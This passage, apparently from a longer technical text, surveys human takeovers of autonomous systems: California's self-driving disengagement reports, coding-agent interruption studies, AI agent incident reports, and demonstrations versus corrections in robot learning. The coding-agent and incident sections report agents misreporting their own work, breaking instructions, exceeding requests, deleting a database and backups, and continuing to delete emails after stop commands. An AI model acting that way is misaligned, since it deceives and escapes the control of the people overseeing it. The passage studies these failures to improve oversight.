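Operators can also keep a policy away from hard conditions. Suppose the arm fails in 2% of attempts in bright light and 20% in dim light, and a tenth of the work is in dim light. Its overall failure rate would be 3.8%. If operators switch to manual control whenever the light fades, the logged rate is only 2%. The log therefore needs to include the work that operators never gave to the policy, and why.

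### California's disengagement reports

The main public record of takeovers comes from self-driving cars in California. Under rules dating from 2014, companies testing these cars on public roads had to report disengagements every year. A disengagement meant that the car's autonomous mode shut off, either because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For cars without a driver, it meant that autonomous mode shut off for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. The reports also described the location and circumstances of each disengagement.

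In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced how far the cars had driven in the year to 30 November 2025 and warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". One reason is the definition, because drivers can disagree about when safety requires a takeover. Companies also test in different places, and the reports leave out private roads, other states and simulations.

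The disengagement reports also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows a company to go beyond testing. According to the State Assembly's paper, Waymo's fleet covered 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, and the company did not have to report disengagements from any miles driven under its deployment permit.

Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, classified 39,273 disengagements, most of them from 2019 to 2022. Test drivers started 77% of them, and the cars' systems started the rest.

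| Cause as classified | Share of disengagements |
|---|---|
| Operator takeover | 38.6% |
| Planning | 17.4% |
| Environment and other road users | 16.2% |
| Control | 15.9% |
| Perception | 9.7% |
| Hardware and software | 2.2% |

The largest class, "operator takeover", describes the driver's response rather than the fault that prompted it. An engineer would have to go back to the original recordings to group these cases into failure modes.

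The disengagement rate calculated from their yearly totals fell from 6.4 per 1,000 miles in 2019 to 1.6 in 2022. The cars may well have improved, but Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz accounted for 61% of all the disengagements. If these three companies tested less, or told their drivers to take over less readily, the statewide rate would fall without any improvement in the cars.

The companies have much better evidence. In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) list the data test cars record, including camera, radar and laser readings and the estimated paths of nearby road users. They argue that companies should publish more of this data for disengagements, near-crashes and crashes, since the public bears some of the risk of testing. The data would also let outsiders simulate what would have happened without a takeover.

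### What replaced the disengagement reports

On 28 April 2026, California replaced the disengagement reports with several narrower measures. The DMV's memo *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires monthly reports for test cars, starting on 26 August 2026, and quarterly reports for deployed cars.

| Measure | Which cars | Bias it reduces | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Tests with a driver; deployed cars that rely on a human as backup | Takeovers out of caution | Bad decisions that the company doesn't class as a malfunction |
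| Hard braking | All tests | Differences in drivers' caution and attention | Failures to brake; roads with limits below 35 mph |
| Immobilisations | Driverless tests; deployed driverless cars | Failures with no driver aboard to take over | Stops that end without a human driver |
| Miles travelled | All | Counts without exposure | How difficult the miles were |

A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. In tests with a driver, companies report a failure when the driver takes over in response to it. These reports exclude cases where a nervous driver takes over from a working car, but they also omit malfunctions that the driver doesn't notice.

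The braking measure needs no human judgement. A company must report any braking harder than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Braking at 6 metres per second squared for 0.6 seconds counts, because it slows the car by 3.6 metres per second, but the same braking for 0.4 seconds is too short. Sudden braking is easy to miss in a disengagement record, because the driver may have no reason to take over once the car has slowed down. Yet it may cause a rear-end collision, and the State Assembly's paper cites a study in which these made up 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022. The count also includes justified braking, such as when a child runs into the road, so companies must report what kind of object triggered it.

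The California State Assembly notes that the DMV used to learn of immobilisations only through social media and news reports. San Francisco's transport authority warned in 2023 that the known cases were probably a fraction of the total, because many happened late at night and few witnesses would think to call 911.

The new definition still misses some stops in traffic lanes. A stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on would not count, nor would one that continues after advice from a remote assistant, since the rules distinguish advice from remote driving. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more but eventually completed their trips.

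None of the measures fully corrects for companies that avoid hard conditions. Dividing by total mileage adjusts for how much a company drives, but it counts a million miles on quiet, dry roads the same as a million in heavy rain.

### Interruptions of software agents

AI agents that write code or use a web browser can leave fuller logs than cars, because software can record every message, command and edit. Engineers can often restore the files and run the agent again. It is harder to decide which human reactions indicate a failure. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, counts a message as pushback if the person corrects, rejects, interrupts or redirects the agent's work. It excludes messages that answer the agent's question or add information the agent could not have had.

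*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from programmers who had agreed to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in 45.7%, where a turn is one request and the agent's response to it. Only 59.4% of the code the agents produced ended up in the version the programmer saved to the project.

Programmers may have discarded sound code and saved faulty code. They kept 65.0% of what the agent produced when agents wrote practically all of the saved code, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote it together. But the code written almost entirely by agents introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line. Baumann and colleagues caution that people may have checked it less.

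Interruptions also depend on how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer checking each action in advance and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, a higher interruption rate doesn't indicate a worse agent. Many interruptions were also unrelated to any fault. In 7% the person had received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about the task.

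Approval is weak evidence that an action was safe. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as reading secret files or running a destructive command, without looking closely. Only 20% of all respondents kept logs or audits of the agent's actions. Acceptance is similarly weak evidence that code is sound. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) studied 6,819 accepted code contributions from agents and found that less central members of a project tended to accept them even when the checks were incomplete.

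*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies failure modes from logs. A language model searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns that had led a developer to object, and a second pass discarded almost half of its findings as unsupported. This left 16,118 episodes, some of which belong to several categories.

| Failure | All sessions | In code editors | On the command line |
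|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than requested | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Agents broke instructions roughly 4 times per 100 turns in editors and 2.5 times per 100 turns on the command line, although broken instructions made up a larger share of episodes on the command line. The rate was higher in editors because episodes of all kinds were more frequent there, at 13.2 per 100 turns compared with 5.1 on the command line. The comparison is uncertain because people tend to delegate larger tasks on the command line, so one turn there may contain more work.

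Silent corrections also distort the order of the list. Developers usually complain when the agent ignores an instruction, but they may fix a small bug without comment. Tang and colleagues therefore expect the logs to miss more cases of faulty code than of ignored instructions. In 26.9% of episodes, the log showed that something had failed but not why.

### Failures that nobody could interrupt

Public incident reports include failures that people noticed too late or could not stop. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 documented incidents with chatbots, coding agents and other AI systems, and found 12 failure modes. Some concern what happens while the agent works, such as doing more than the user asked (261 incidents). Others develop over months, such as unhealthy dependence on the agent (54). The modes most relevant to intervention logs concern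 what happens after an error:

| Failure mode | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error in time | 152 | A coding agent reversed the logic of a login check, and more than 170 apps went live with the flaw |
| Nobody had time to act | 60 | A coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| The attempt to stop the agent failed | 42 | An agent kept deleting emails after repeated commands to stop |
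| Nobody could repair the damage | 42 | An agent erased an entire drive partition, and recovery largely failed |

The agent was working with high autonomy in 54 of the 60 incidents in which nobody had time to act. Closer supervision would not have helped in a case like the nine-second deletion. Requiring approval before any deletion could have given someone the chance to refuse, but only if they read the request.

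These counts describe what people reported publicly, not how often each failure occurs. They also omit some public reports. When Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 database entries their search had passed over, they found 23 relevant incidents, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of failure modes was more reliable than the counts.

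The email incident also shows why a log must record who is in control. The user sent stop commands from a phone, but the agent continued until the user reached a computer and ended the program. By then, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. A log that marked the first stop command as a takeover would have shown the user in control while the agent was still deleting emails.

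## Choosing between demonstrations and interventions

Once a team knows which mistakes its robot makes, it has to decide how its operators should spend their time. They could record more demonstrations, or supervise the robot and correct it when it goes wrong. If the robot learns by copying, the two sources compare as follows:

| | Demonstrations | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| States in the data | Those a competent person reaches | Those the policy reaches, including after its own mistakes |
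| Human time per useful step | Rises as the policy learns most of what people show it | Corrections are short, but waits between them grow as failures become rare |
| Attention | Constant control of one robot | Constant watching, or interruptions if the robot calls for help |
| Risk during collection | The operator's mistakes | The policy's mistakes as well |
| Need for a working policy | None | The policy must get through part of the task |
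| Value after the policy changes | Stays much the same | Falls if the new policy no longer makes the same mistakes |
| Highest skill it can teach | What the operator can do at the controls | The same, often from a more awkward starting point |

The rows on risk and on the need for a working policy are the least disputed. A demonstrator can drop a mug, but in a supervised run the policy may drop it before the supervisor steps in. Gao and colleagues point out that such a failure can also leave the robot in a state where it can't continue its original plan. If the policy fails at the first step of every attempt, the supervisor ends up giving full demonstrations. The other rows depend more on how people collect the data and train on them.

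### Better at recovering, worse at the task

A policy trained only on recoveries can get much better at recovering but much worse at the ordinary task. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. The team trained π0.5 on 2,520 demonstrations of simulated kitchen and study tasks, then had this fixed version attempt ten kinds of task at five levels of difficulty. They kept 629 of its failures, 245 for training and 384 for testing.

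The simulator could restore the exact state at any moment of a failed attempt. For each training failure, a person marked a short period in which the failure must have begun, and a computer picked ten random moments within it. The person then took over from each moment with a 3D mouse and tried to finish the task, restarting from the same moment if that didn't work. After 2,823 attempts, the team had 2,400 accepted recoveries from 240 failures, with a median length of 16 seconds. They set 80 of these aside to check their software.

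The team then trained copies of the original policy on different data, each for 12,134 updates, so that extra training alone could not explain a difference between them. To test recovery, the team restarted each copy in the middle of failures it had not trained on and gave it 60 seconds to finish the task. The recovery column below covers the three easier levels, which the team had chosen in advance for the main test, and the other columns cover all five. The strict limit is 1.1 times the average demonstration length.

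| Additional training data | Recovery from failures | Success from normal starts, 60 seconds | Success from normal starts, strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| The same demonstrations again | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Half recoveries, half demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |

Cloning the recoveries raised the recovery rate by 29.4 percentage points more than further training on demonstrations did (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 44.7). Much of this gain was new ability. From states where the original policy had failed all three attempts, the policy trained on recoveries succeeded 46.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the policy trained further on demonstrations.

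But success from normal starts fell by 30.0 points. Mixing in demonstrations reduced that loss to 16.5 points with the 60-second limit. With the strict limit, it only reduced the loss from 33.2 points with recoveries alone to 30.9.

The difference between the two limits suggests that much of the problem is speed. The original demonstrators had used virtual-reality controllers. The 3D mouse capped each movement command at a quarter of the maximum, and 19–25% of the steps in the original demonstrations exceeded that cap on each axis. The policy copied the slower movements. When it succeeded from a normal start, it typically took 1.77 times the average length of a demonstration, whereas the original policy took about as long as a demonstration. Forgetting may also have contributed. The policy ran out of time in 73.5% of normal starts, and the records don't show whether it was still progressing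 slowly or had got stuck.

In Li and colleagues' study, one person, who was also an author, marked all the failures and performed all the recoveries. The study used one starting policy, one training run per method and no real robot. The effect ranged from a loss of 1.4 points on one task to a gain of 73.6 on another. More importantly for this choice, the study compared new recoveries with old demonstrations. The person spent 5.4 hours marking failures and 14.0 hours controlling the simulated robot, and the study does not show how much new demonstrations collected in the same time would have helped.

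### Ten more demonstrations, or two minutes of corrections

Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, compared new demonstrations with corrections on a real two-armed robot, using seven tasks such as folding a towel and packing a box. They first trained a policy for each task on 30 demonstrations, and these policies succeeded in 30.9% of attempts on average. They then added either ten more full demonstrations or corrections from ten successful supervised runs, which they collected in two rounds, retraining after each round.

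AutoIntervene automatically switches control between the policy and a person. It stores the recordings the policy trained on, and compares them with the current camera images and the next 40 actions the policy proposes. If the images look unfamiliar, or the actions differ from those that worked in similar situations, the proposal fails the check. After two failures in a row, the system gives control to the person. The policy keeps proposing actions in the background, and it gets control back when two proposals in a row pass.

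Both parts of the check matter. When the researchers moved a box by 5 cm so that the robot missed the lid, the full system called for help in all ten attempts. A version that compared only the actions never called for help, because the policy still produced a normal movement towards the box's original position.

Two rounds of corrections raised the average success rate to 80.0% and took 123 seconds of extra human control per task. Collecting ten more demonstrations instead raised it to only 56.0% and took 466 seconds, so the corrections needed about 74% less recorded control time. When a person decided when to take over and hand back control, the success rate was 68.6% after 180 seconds.

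Tang and Zhi think that automatic switching did better because it returned control promptly. In the mug attempt, the correction lasted 20 steps, and the robot then carried the mug to the shelf in 30. If the person had kept control until the end, only 40% of the recorded human steps would have corrected the mistake. The rest would have demonstrated something the policy could already do, diluting the correction in training. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately from the timing of the takeovers. Manual switching also did slightly better on two of the seven tasks.

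The 74% saving also needs some caution, because the ten extra demonstrations took 47 seconds each on average, compared with 33 seconds for the original 30. At the original pace, the saving would have been 62%. Both figures exclude the time people spent watching the robot. Ten supervised runs probably last about as long as ten demonstrations, so an operator who has to stay next to the robot saves effort but little time.

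Tang and Zhi measured success on complete tasks, so their corrections did not damage normal performance the way Li and colleagues' recoveries did. Two differences may explain this. In each round, two-thirds of the training examples came from earlier data, and operators made corrections by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copied directly, which avoids the limits of a slow 3D mouse. Neither study isolates these factors, but keeping old demonstrations in the training data and using the same controls for demonstrations and corrections require no extra operator time.

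### The cost of watching and switching

Hoque and colleagues, who developed ThriftyDAgger, define the burden on a supervisor as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the delay caused by switching to the robot and back, and I is the average number of human actions per takeover. Both L and I are in steps. In their study with ten people, SafeDAgger called for help 22.1 times per session and needed 234 human actions in total. ThriftyDAgger called 7.9 times and needed 179. If switching took no time, the burdens would be 234 and 179. If each switch cost as much time as ten actions, they would be 455 and 258, so frequent short requests can be much more expensive than they look.

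The burden formula does not count the effort of watching the robots. With the same switching delay, HG-DAgger would have a burden of 304, well below SafeDAgger's, even though its users had to watch the robots constantly. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants reported more mental load and frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with ThriftyDAgger or LazyDAgger. The study was small and used simulated robots, but it suggests that constant watching and frequent interruptions are both tiring.

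Corrections can seem to take less human time than they do if the time spent watching the robot isn't counted. In Hoque and colleagues' ring-threading task, the cloning policy reached 24% after receiving fifteen extra demonstrations, or 1,317 steps. The HG-DAgger policy reached 57% with a similar amount of extra human data, 1,705 steps of correction. Per human action, the corrections were far more useful. But the person also watched the robot take 8,295 steps. If all steps took equally long, the same time would have been enough for about 112 more demonstrations. The experiment does not show how well a policy would have done with those.

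### Previewing the robot's next movement

A supervisor who can see what the robot is about to do can step in before it makes a mistake. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that draws the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds over the real workspace and updates it every half second. If the path shows the gripper heading for a pot before it has picked up a carrot, the operator can take over while the carrot is still within easy reach.

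A policy learns fewer unnecessary movements from early corrections than from late ones. If a person waits until a gripper has closed and missed the object, the correction starts with opening the gripper and backing away. A cloned policy may then copy this movement when nothing is wrong. In 120 successful attempts by cloned policies, Jiang and colleagues counted 214 of these unnecessary recoveries after training on ordinary corrections and 21 after training on corrections made with the preview.

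The preview had much less effect on the success rate unless the training method also changed. While the person is in control, the policy continues to propose its next 1.5 seconds of movement. Jiang and colleagues pair each proposal the person rejected with what the robot actually did next, and add the following loss to ordinary cloning on the demonstrations:

loss = −ln σ(β(ℓ_rejected − ℓ_executed)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

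Here ℓ is the policy's usual imitation loss for a movement, and β sets how strongly the difference between the two losses counts. Suppose β = 1 and the policy's loss is 0.5 for the rejected movement and 0.9 for the executed one, so it still favours the rejected movement. The preference loss is then 0.91. If training swaps the two values, the preference loss falls to 0.51. This method uses the person's disapproval of the policy's plan as well as the correction, while cloning uses only the correction.

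The next table shows success rates averaged over four real tasks. The policies started with at most ten demonstrations per task and received corrections from five supervised attempts.

| Corrections | Cloning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Five attempts without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| Five attempts with the preview | 40% | 54% |
| Three without and two with the preview | 52% | 12% |

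The preview alone made little difference with cloning, but it raised the average from 31% to 54% with preference training. Cloning a mixture of early and late corrections did almost as well, at 52%, possibly because late corrections show how to recover from a problem and early ones show how to avoid it. Preference training on the same mixture did very badly, and the reason is unclear from the experiment. Each task had only 25 test attempts per method, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

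Jiang and colleagues expect the preview to make supervision less demanding, because operators no longer have to guess what the robot will do. Their experiments compare success rates and robot behaviour, so they don't show whether operators find supervision easier. A planned path also can't reveal every mistake, since the gripper may follow the right path and still let a wet mug slip.

### How long corrections stay useful

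A demonstration of how to shelve a mug stays correct whichever policy the robot is running. A correction also stays correct after the policy changes, since a gripper that has stopped 2 cm short should always move further. But if the new policy no longer stops short, the robot will rarely need that example. Pairs of rejected and executed movements may lose their value sooner, because the policy learns little from them once it no longer proposes the rejected movement.

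The available evidence doesn't show how quickly this happens. Tang and Zhi kept all earlier corrections and added new ones in each round. Over three rounds, success on two longer tasks rose from 28% to 88% and from 8% to 48%. Adding ten demonstrations instead raised it to only 52% and 28%. The old corrections evidently did not prevent improvement, but Tang and Zhi did not remove them to test whether they still helped.

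### A budget of ten hours

Suppose one operator has ten hours to improve a policy for the mug task. A simple calculation can compare demonstrations with supervised runs under these assumptions:

- An attempt takes one minute, whether the operator demonstrates or supervises.
- Each failure needs one takeover, which adds half a minute.
- An example is useful if it shows what to do in a situation where the current policy would fail.
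- A quarter of failures come from the policy's own slips, such as stopping short of the handle. The rest come from starting situations it hasn't learned, such as a mug lying on its side, which occur equally often in demonstrations.
- The policy doesn't change during the ten hours, and its success rate comes from tests without help, because a count of takeovers would also reflect the supervisor's caution.

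If the policy succeeds in 10% of attempts, 600 demonstrations contain 600 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 405 useful demonstrations. A supervised attempt takes 87 seconds on average, so there is time for 414 attempts, which produce 372 corrections. At a success rate of 90%, the same calculation gives 45 useful demonstrations or 57 corrections.

| Use of the ten hours | Useful examples at 10% initial success | Useful examples at 90% initial success |
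|---|---|---|
| Only demonstrations | 405 | 45 |
| Five hours of each | 389 | 51 |
| Only supervised runs | 372 | 57 |

Demonstrations are slightly better for the weak policy, and supervised runs are slightly better for the strong one. This result depends heavily on the share of failures caused by the policy's own slips. Demonstrations produce more useful examples only if slips cause less than about 31% of failures for the weak policy, or about 5% for the strong one. As with the break-even point for a queried label, the better choice also depends on how much extra human time a targeted example takes.

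An even split always falls between the two extremes in this calculation because the policy never changes. It would make sense to train a weak policy on demonstrations first, then supervise it once it gets through most of the task. Otherwise, many of the 372 corrections might address mistakes that the next version no longer makes. The calculation also treats all useful examples as equally valuable. It ignores the risk of losing normal performance, so the old demonstrations should stay in the training data whichever source the team chooses.

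Reducing the time spent watching would matter more than changing the split between demonstrations and corrections. With the strong policy, the 57 corrections take less than half an hour, and the operator spends the other nine and a half hours watching. If a reliable alarm signaled when a robot needed help, the operator could do other work until then, and ten hours of correcting would produce 1,200 examples. Collecting that many at a 90% success rate would require about 21 robots running for ten hours, with no two needing help at the same time.

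Such an alarm is hard to build. In Tang and Zhi's test with the box, LazyDAgger raised false alarms in eight of ten normal attempts and another earlier method in nine, while their own system raised none. A simulator can also remove the waiting, by restoring saved failures. At the rate Li and colleagues achieved, ten hours of marking and correcting would yield about 1,240 recoveries, not counting setup time.

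### When copying is not enough

More human data of either kind won't help much if the operator can't perform the task as well as the robot needs to. Suppose the fastest operator takes eight seconds to insert a plug because the controls don't let them feel the contact. Neither their demonstrations nor their corrections will contain a five-second insertion. Selecting the best attempts only partly helps. Li and colleagues' operator succeeded in 89% of takeover attempts, and the training data contained only successes, but they were still slow.

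A robot can learn more from practice with a reward than from demonstrations or interventions, because it can try movements that no person has shown it. If it loses one point every second, a faster insertion scores higher even if nobody has demonstrated it. RECAP, which includes such practice, doubled throughput on some difficult tasks. Practice is also the better choice when people can judge a result but can't produce it, or when a mistake happens too quickly for anyone to correct.

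Applying a reward to old recordings may not be enough to improve much on cloning. Li and colleagues also trained a policy on both recoveries and failed attempts, using estimates of how good each action was. It recovered from 53.5% of failures, only 1.5 points more than the policy that cloned the recoveries, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.2 to 5.1 points. The training did not include trying out the policy's new behaviour and learning from the results.

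To practise, the robot needs a reliable test of success and attempts that are cheap and safe enough to repeat. It must also succeed occasionally, or a reward for success gives it nothing to learn from. A policy that succeeds once in 1,000 one-minute attempts takes almost 17 hours on average to reach its first success. If demonstrations or corrections first raise the success rate to 10%, that average falls to ten minutes.
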